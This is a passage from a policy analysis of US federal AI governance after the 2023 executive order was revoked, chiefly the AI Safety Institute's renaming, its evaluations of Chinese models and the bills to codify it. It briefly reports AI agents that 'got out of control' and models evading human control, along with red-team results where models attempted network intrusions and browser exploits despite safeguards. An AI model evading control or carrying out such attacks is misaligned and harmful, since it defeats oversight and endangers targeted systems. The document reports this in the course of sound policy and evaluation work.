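The statutes explain only part of the continuity. They required OMB to issue guidance and agencies to list their uses of AI, but they left much of the content to OMB. M-25-21 cites only Trump's own orders as the basis for chief AI officers, a post that agencies had to create under Biden's order. The post suited an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly. The safeguards are harder to explain by self-interest alone, though a faulty system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits also causes problems for the agency.

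Young included a note in M-24-10 asking courts to treat its requirements as separate, so that if a judge blocked one, the others would stand. The note could help in a lawsuit, but it could not stop a new budget director from withdrawing the whole memo.

Analyses of the two OMB memos differ mainly in emphasis. Brookings' *New OMB Memos Signal Continuity in Federal AI Policy* sees them as continuing earlier policy. ML Strategies (2025) stresses the removal of requirements that might slow agencies down, but notes that some civil rights and privacy safeguards remain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) finds similar elements in a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency. With that flexibility, two agencies could follow the same memo and protect people very unequally.

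### Research computing and NIST's guidance

The National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers computing power, data and models they could not afford themselves. A task force that Congress set up in 2020 designed it. Biden gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot based on that design, using whatever agencies and companies could contribute, and the foundation started it in January 2024.

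The pilot continued after the revocation. The foundation did not need the 2023 order to support research, and Trump's action plan of July 2025 called for a lasting version. By 2026 the resource had enough support for a vote on codifying it. It also fits Patashnik's account of lasting reforms better than most of the order does, because university researchers were using it and would notice if it closed. Its weakness is money, because a pilot that borrows computers from agencies and companies can shrink without anyone cancelling it.

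NIST's guidance needed even less support. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and NIST published it in July 2024. No company had to follow it, so the revocation removed no obligation, and the finished document could still be useful.

One connection did break: developers no longer have to send Commerce the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance.

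### Screening of synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA by mail. Screening means the supplier checks whether the requested sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Biden included screening in his 2023 AI order because AI might help more people design harmful sequences, which they would then need a supplier to make.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, almost exactly on schedule. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require the laboratories they paid to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework; the government did not regulate the suppliers directly. The condition also covered benchtop machines that make DNA, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*,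 from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office.

Trump's January 2025 revocation left the framework in place, but on 5 May 2025 he signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025, and in September 2026 ASPR was still telling visitors that a new version was coming. Legis1 (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service had found no replacement by July, although it mistakenly attributes the May 2025 order to Biden.

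It is unclear whether the old condition still applies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) treats it as countermanded and calls the way forward uncertain. A laboratory could reasonably wonder whether to comply with rules the government has promised to change. This loss came through neglect, so a count of revoked orders would miss it.

Screening itself is better established than the condition was. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and the industry turned that guidance into standards, which it updated in 2017. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a law would mostly require what responsible companies already do. Those companies have a reason to support one, since it would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White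 House officials also called for mandatory screening in a letter covered by GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

So industry practice kept much of the screening going, but it is weakest against customers with bad intentions, the ones it most needs to stop, because they will look for a supplier that does not screen.

### Labour and civil-rights guidance

The 2023 order gave the Labor Secretary 180 days to publish principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and staff monitoring. Agencies then had to consider encouraging employers to adopt them. The Attorney General had to coordinate enforcement of civil-rights laws against discrimination by AI and bring together the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days.

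Most of this was advice, coordination or a reminder of existing law. For example, Biden told the Labor Department to make clear that employers who use AI to track work must still pay for all hours worked, which the Fair Labor Standards Act already required. An employer who underpays staff because of faulty software still violates that law.

The revocation ended the White House's instruction to promote this work, and the administration used the January 2025 review to invite agencies to withdraw what they had produced. OMB showed the administration's leaning in M-25-21 by keeping the ban on unlawful discrimination while cutting the duty to promote equity. Workers' rights therefore survived better than the help in using them. Workers need that help because someone rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program made the decision, let alone which law the decision broke.

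### The national security memorandum

M-24-10 did not cover AI in military and intelligence systems. Biden had ordered a separate memorandum on those systems within 270 days, and he signed it on 24 October 2024, three months late. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, is nearly 40 pages long. An analysis by the think tank CSIS, *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, confirms that the 2023 order required it.

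NSM-25 was a separate presidential document, so revoking the 2023 order did not cancel it. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but he left it in place for more than sixteen months. A president could revoke either document alone, yet NSM-25 lasted about nineteen months, longer than the order that produced it.

*Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them depend on single suppliers. The new memorandum calls for faster adoption, models from several companies, and contracts that prevent a supplier from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval.

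Trump's memorandum also requires considerable testing of military and intelligence systems, which must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to propose standard tests for these qualities. He gave other officials 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which should match civilian rules such as M-25-21 as far as appropriate. Some of the Biden-era safeguards that OMB kept could therefore reach military systems through the memorandum.

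*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (EPIC, 2026) argues that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets it, along with an executive order from the same week, as a turn towards caution. The two pieces focus on different risks. The memorandum sets demanding requirements for whether a system works and whether commanders can control it, but does less to protect people the system might harm. Biden had asked for safeguards for people in the United States and, in some contexts, foreigners abroad, whereas Trump's text refers to the privacy of American citizens. The memorandum's effect will depend largely on the policies that agencies write under it, and it has a classified annex.

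### Provisions, duties or dollars

Counted by provision, the 2023 order survived fairly well. Of the nine parts in the table, three have successors, one continued and one was already complete. Selecting these nine probably makes the losses look larger, because many of the order's 100-odd tasks were single reports that agencies had already finished. Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 directly ended only the reporting duty and the White House's backing for the labour and civil-rights guidance. The other changes required further decisions, made over the next seventeen months.

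The successors vary in how much they kept, though. M-25-21 clearly counts as a survivor, since a chief AI officer appointed in 2024 could have stayed in the job under it. It is more generous to count the national security memorandum. If the memorandum counts as a loss, four of the nine parts survived or were complete.

Legal duties on companies fared much worse. The order set out two main ones, for developers and for cloud providers, and neither is in force under it. The memos on agency use do not fill the gap, because M-25-21 would not apply to a company that trained a very dangerous model but did not sell it to the government. For people who worried mainly about the most capable models, these duties were the most important part of the order, though Commerce had completed very little of the work on them.

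Survival is hardest to measure in dollars, because the order involved so little direct spending that hardly any was lost when it ended. One of its few spending figures is up to $2 million in prizes for programmes that help small businesses. Companies also saved little from its end. At $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours of reporting would have cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

Counting the money to which the order attached conditions changes the answer again. Most federal spending on AI contracts still comes with conditions, because the contracting rules continued in a new form. But the DNA screening requirement has been stalled since May 2025. It was supposed to apply to laboratories that receive federal life-science research funding, which totals tens of billions of dollars a year, and was probably the order's largest source of financial leverage.

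## How the institute was renamed, narrowed and kept

The 2023 order had not created the AI Safety Institute, so the institute survived when the order was revoked in January 2025. Nobody in the new administration chose to close it. It came closest to disappearing a month later, because of a round of layoffs unrelated to AI.

### A narrow escape in early 2025

By then the institute had no permanent head. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year. The institute also played no part in the February AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Raimondo had launched the institute at the first summit in the same series. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation, and the United States refused to sign a declaration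 on responsible AI.

On 19 February news broke that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reported that the government-wide cuts, led by Elon Musk's "efficiency" team DOGE, fell on employees who were still on probation, usually in their first year in the job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, so Meyer concluded that it was "effectively done for".

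This was a weakness, but haste did not cause it. If Commerce had spent another year planning the institute, even more of its staff would have been new in February 2025.

Axios reported that the institute narrowly avoided the worst of the cuts, and described it as important to both Republicans and Democrats. It is not clear exactly who saved it, but it had useful allies. Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST was "an essential hub of knowledge" on AI, and that he wanted the world to adopt American AI standards as it had adopted American cybersecurity standards. Outside defenders made arguments the administration might accept. Brad Carson, head of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

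### What Lutnick changed in June 2025

The administration first planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios reported that an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Lutnick was still talking about safety on 27 May, when he told an awards ceremony that people want a place to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate.

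A week later, on 3 June, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. It stayed inside NIST. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center, which compare with the institute's founding mission as follows.

| Subject | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
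|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Test models for emerging risks | Run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American ones, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
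| Relations with other countries | Work with allies on a level playing field for companies | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards |

The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" and that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

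The clearest loss was the work on identifying AI-generated content. In March 2024 Kelly had made watermarking a focus of the institute, alongside reducing the risks from models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The word "demonstrable" could have caused a bigger loss, because it might exclude dangers nobody had yet seen, such as a model evading human control. Lutnick's list mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. In practice, the wording did not limit the institute's work in this way. By autumn 2026, after several companies' AI agents had got out of control, the institute was publishing advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

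The word "unclassified" left classified testing to other agencies, and in June 2026 Trump gave those agencies a much larger part in judging the most capable models.

Two early readings of the change disagreed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Carson's group, called it the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said it reflected support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie was closer to the truth about testing, since the institute kept the agreements and the main dangers to test for. Carvao was right that the purpose had changed, and the new purpose affected which results the public would see.

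### More changes of name

The institute's consortium of companies, universities and other groups kept "Safety" in its name for almost another year. At the end of May 2026, NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, saying the change reflected "newly expanded goals" (The National, 2026). Those goals were AI innovation and adoption, and NIST said the change would help it carry out Trump's AI action plan. But the consortium's six new task groups would all work on aspects of measuring and evaluating AI.

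The institute was renamed a second time that autumn, for reasons unrelated to its work. At the end of September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By 12 October the institute was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

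The institute's mission barely changed. The six tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, except that "AI" is now "SI" and two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory now refer to NIST staff.

### Testing Chinese models

Under Trump's action plan of July 2025, the renamed institute was to work with leading American developers, test frontier models for national security risks, and examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Most of what the public has seen came from the last task. In NIST's list of the institute's output since June 2025, all the evaluations of named models are of Chinese models, with American models used for comparison.

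The series began on 30 September 2025 with several DeepSeek models. NIST's headline cited "shortcomings and risks", and the evaluation described significant security vulnerabilities. In November the institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The next Chinese model to take the lead was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the institute tested in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was about eight months behind the best American models overall.

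The gap looked smaller that summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was probably the world's most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

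GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. However, the model seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. The institute added that safeguards on an open-weight model offer limited protection because people who run it on their own computers can get around them.

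The most detailed results come from a test of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart. In one exercise, the testers told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small, badly protected businesses.

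A second exercise, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested how far models could get in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

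The two institutes published these findings on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the model's weights. That timing is useful for an open-weight model because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

This work helps explain why the institute lasted. Checking whether a Chinese model can help someone hack a company takes much the same skills and tests as checking an American one. Competition with China gave Republicans a reason to pay for those skills even if they did not share the Biden administration's worries.

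Much less is public about the institute's work on American models, including what it has learned under the agreements it signed with more companies in May 2026. An episode that June suggests its opinion could matter. Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models out of concern about their hacking abilities, and lifted them after about two weeks. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own account of what the researchers concluded, and the company had a clear incentive to repeat only the favorable part.

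The institute also gained partners within the government. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, to develop tests and run them jointly with other agencies. The first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST had justified the taskforce by citing Biden's national security memorandum, which Trump replaced in June 2026, but the institute has separate instructions in Lutnick's mission statement to work with most of the same agencies.

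The institute also did less visible work. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, evaluate AI before agencies use it, and it published guidance on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring models after release.

### Two directors in four months

The institute's leadership was much less stable than its work. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director, but he left within days. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by the trade publication MeriTalk, he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

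According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official said the department had "decided to move in a different direction" and thanked Burns for being willing to serve. By the department's account, Burns was still going through the hiring process and had not properly started.

The two accounts are mostly consistent. They differ on whether Burns had started the job, but Commerce gave no reason for dropping him that would contradict the Post's. It is still odd that the White House could have been surprised, since Anthropic was Burns's most recent employer. Most likely, Commerce made the appointment without checking it properly with the White House.

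Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). But when the department announced Fall as the institute's next director in April, it praised the scientific leadership he would bring and gave no hint that the appointment was temporary.

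Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press (AP) published a report on the institute, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The AP called the institute "tiny" and mentioned departures, but did not say how many people had left. It put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. That has to cover specialist staff and the computing needed to test very large models. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. The company presumably did not expect to fail many of the institute's tests, and it may also have preferred one competent federal tester to several poor ones.

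### Did the institute stop publishing?

The AP also reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's website does not support this, at least as a description of the whole second half of 2026.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. The institute was to keep testing internally. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed the week before. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought it gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

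Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's role but asked that the institute be free to publish "to the extent possible", pointing out that its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The institute was publishing again within three weeks.

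| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | The institute publishes its GLM-5.2 assessment |
| 23 July | It publishes the joint Kimi K3 assessment, which it updates on 12 August |
| After 14 August | NIST posts an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 |
| After late September | The institute publishes practices for handling incidents in training and testing |
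| 8 November | The AP reports that publishing has stopped |
| 24 November | The institute publishes draft guidance on measuring "uplift" |

NIST's list of publications does not date the two items marked "after". GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August, so the item about it must be later. The incident practices appeared under the institute's newest name, which it did not have before late September. They may have come out shortly before or after the AP's story. The last item, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how much a model adds to what people could do without it. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

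The AP also made a narrower claim, which is easier to reconcile with this record. It said that the institute had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing, and that Congress began asking why in August, although Budd had asked in June. NIST's list shows no evaluation of a named model after GLM-5.3, so by November the institute may well have gone weeks or months without publishing one, while it continued to publish advice on how to test.

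The effect of the June pause itself is less clear. The institute had published no separate evaluation of an American model since its renaming, and its reports on Chinese models resumed in July. The pause may have stopped reports on American models that were still in preparation, or it may have stopped very little.

### Reporting to the White House

Control of the institute was also moving. In about April 2026, around the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. In October the news site The Information reported that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and answer to the two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a White House official's explanation that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were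 made.

A month later, the AP cited two former officials who said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute still formally belonged to Commerce.

Critics fear that politics could now influence judgments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that such institutions should be run by "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

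The institute never had much formal independence. No statute protects it, although the AP calls it an independent division of Commerce. In 2025 and 2026 the Commerce Department renamed it, rewrote its mission and replaced its director as it pleased. Any independence it had came from custom and from NIST's reputation as an apolitical technical agency. Critics still have a specific reason to worry about the new arrangement, because Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom the institute's leaders were due to report, had helped to order the pause in June.

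The institute's recent publications do little to settle the matter. Its reports on Chinese models look careful and include findings awkward for Americans, such as how quickly those models were closing the gap with American ones. But no one in the White House had much reason to suppress these reports. The real test would be a finding that a powerful American company's new model was dangerous, and the public has not yet seen how the institute would handle one.

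Supporters of the move argue that being closer to the president could give the institute more influence and perhaps more money. More influence is plausible, because a tester who can reach the White House has a better chance of delaying a dangerous release than one whose warnings must pass through Commerce, particularly when Commerce and the White House are not coordinating well. The budget, however, was still $10 million in November, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

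## Why Congress had not written the institute into law

Members of Congress tried twice to write the institute into law. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024, and a House committee approved another in June 2026 with no votes against it. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### What codification would have changed

Codification means writing an existing body into a statute, so that only Congress can legally abolish it. A House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is a good guide to what this would have meant. As first drafted, it would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the institute inside NIST and three months to appoint a director.

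The director would have to evaluate frontier systems built in the United States as well as those built in hostile countries. These evaluations could add American models to a public record made up of Chinese ones, but the director could choose whether to publish the results. Anything a company handed over would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company. The institute would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council, but it would get no power to make or enforce rules.

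If this bill had been law from the start of 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not have closed or renamed the institute without Congress. The February 2025 layoffs would have threatened it just as much, because they targeted NIST's newest employees even though NIST itself has a statute. Commerce could still have replaced directors at will, because the bill gives them no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The bill leaves publication to the director, who could have cited it to object when officials paused the institute's public reports in June 2026, but the Commerce Secretary could then have appointed someone more compliant.

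Nor would a statute have guaranteed any money, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed.

The bill would also expire five years after enactment. If Trump had signed it in December 2026, it would have kept the institute in law past the change of president in January 2029, until the end of 2031. After that, the institute would presumably have depended on the Commerce Secretary's goodwill again.

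### The 2024 bills

In April 2024, less than six months after Commerce announced the institute, four senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to write the institute into law. The sponsors were Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, approved the bill at the end of July.

The House was slower. Members introduced a counterpart on 9 September, and the House Science Committee approved it by voice vote two days later, according to Congress Docket. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* lists it among the nine AI bills the committee passed that day. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, recommended the package to his party on the grounds that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", as he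 told FedScoop.

In October, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed a letter asking congressional leaders to write the institute into law before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that later defended the institute against layoffs, organised the letter with a trade association for technology companies.

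The most important objector was Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He had argued in the Wall Street Journal that March that Biden's approach to AI would stifle the industry, which he thought should develop under light regulation, as the internet had. Cruz also opposed the administration's emphasis on equity, and the bill left his committee with language against federal policies that would steer AI toward it. Democrats who wanted to write the institute into law would have had to accept that language or get it removed.

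Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber. The last week of September was the final one for legislation until after the election, according to MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*. Supporters hoped to use the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House's AI working group, promised to fight for floor time for a related bill on AI incidents, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). Then Republicans won the White House and the Senate, which gave them good reason to wait a few weeks and write AI policy on their own terms. Every unfinished bill expired when the old Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

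Congress seems to have had trouble finishing almost any AI bill, including ones that hardly anyone opposed, so hostility to the institute may not explain why it was never codified. The CREATE AI Act would have codified the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing programme for researchers. It had passed committees in both chambers by September 2024 but was never enacted. The LIFT AI Act, about teaching schoolchildren to understand AI, also failed. Both bills were back before the House Science Committee in June 2026, starting the process again.

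### Obernolte's bill of June 2026

Obernolte introduced the second codification bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. Its sponsors included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who by then chaired the Science Committee. The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its existing initials, CAISI. The 2024 House bill was about evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill's official title omits those words, which shows how Republicans and Democrats now described the institute's job.

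The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. Its record shows that members added several tasks by voice vote, including standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking progress in getting AI to do AI research. The last of these is close to the concerns of the original advocates of an AI safety institute.

The committee also voted 29 to 0 for a new version of the CREATE AI Act. Obernolte worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

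The members agreed on nearly everything except the institute's funding. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The bill also lets the institute hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift that limit of 15 as well.

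Babin, the committee chairman, fully supported a higher figure in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* and thought it should perhaps exceed what the amendments proposed. But he wanted to authorise the institute in a way that would not "undermine future progress on the bill". He presumably expected $100 million to draw more opposition on the House floor than $20 million would. In July, Obernolte was still arguing that the institute would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

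### What Congress actually paid

Congress was already funding the institute without having authorised it in law. FedScoop reports that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

The fiscal 2026 money came in a spending act that Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In an explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, lawmakers directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and to put "up to" $10 million of its AI effort through the institute. Because the $10 million was a maximum, Commerce could have given the institute much less and still followed the instruction.

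For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the House spending bill included $725 million for NIST's research, excluding local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The institute's funding would have to come from money of that kind. Congress meanwhile turned to a short-term stopgap package (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's spending, which is consistent with the $10 million budget the Associated Press reported in November.

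A lack of money does not explain the low figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in total. Obernolte's $100 million would be roughly an eighth of 1% of that, and would have given the institute slightly more funding than its British counterpart.

### The preemption bargain

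On 4 June, three weeks before the committee vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a far more ambitious proposal, a 269-page discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would write the institute into law, place duties on AI developers, and cover worker programmes, cybersecurity and research. It would also preempt some state laws, meaning that federal law would override them.

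| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised money | $20 million a year for six fiscal years | $100 million a year for three fiscal years, plus fees |
| Institute's statute expires | After five years | After three years |
| Specially hired experts | At most 15 | No limit |
| Institute's role in regulation | None | Licenses private auditors, receives incident reports, refers cases to the Attorney General |
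| State laws | No preemption | Three-year preemption of laws on developing models |

The draft would have made the institute much stronger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and auditors licensed by the institute would have checked them. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. The draft used the same computing threshold for a frontier model as the 2023 order, 10^26 operations, so it would have restored a version of the company duties that Trump had ended. It would also have returned the work on identifying AI-generated content, which Lutnick had left out of the institute's mission.

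The fees would help the institute last, because it could collect them from auditors and large developers to cover its costs and spend them without waiting for Congress to appropriate money. Nothing else in either proposal would have protected it if Congress had cut its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. However, a regulator that depends on fees from a handful of companies may become reluctant to upset them.

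In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use and deploy the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that names some of the laws affected. The draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarking. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal replacement.

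The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), although two of the draft's six backers were Democrats other than Trahan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

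So ARI, which had organised the 2024 letter asking for a statute, was campaigning against the proposal that would have given the institute the most money and authority. Its position was reasonable, because states had passed the only binding American laws on frontier safety, and three years is a long time to stop them from responding to new dangers. The claim that the draft would freeze consumer protections in general is weaker, since the draft was meant to exempt laws on using and deploying AI. Critics replied that the preemption would reach further in practice than its sponsors intended. That is quite possible, because its reach would depend heavily on where courts drew the line between developing AI and using or deploying it.

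The three-year limits also gave the institute's supporters leverage. The institute's statute and the preemption of state laws would expire at about the same time, so companies that wanted to extend the preemption would have to return to Congress, where supporters could ask for the institute's renewal in exchange. H.R. 9363 gives no industry a comparable reason to push for the bill. Its supporters agree that the institute is useful, and so far that has been enough for a unanimous committee vote.

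### What the July bill took from the draft

On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced the frontier-oversight part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules by setting one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. The bill therefore kept preemption but applied it to a narrower subject.

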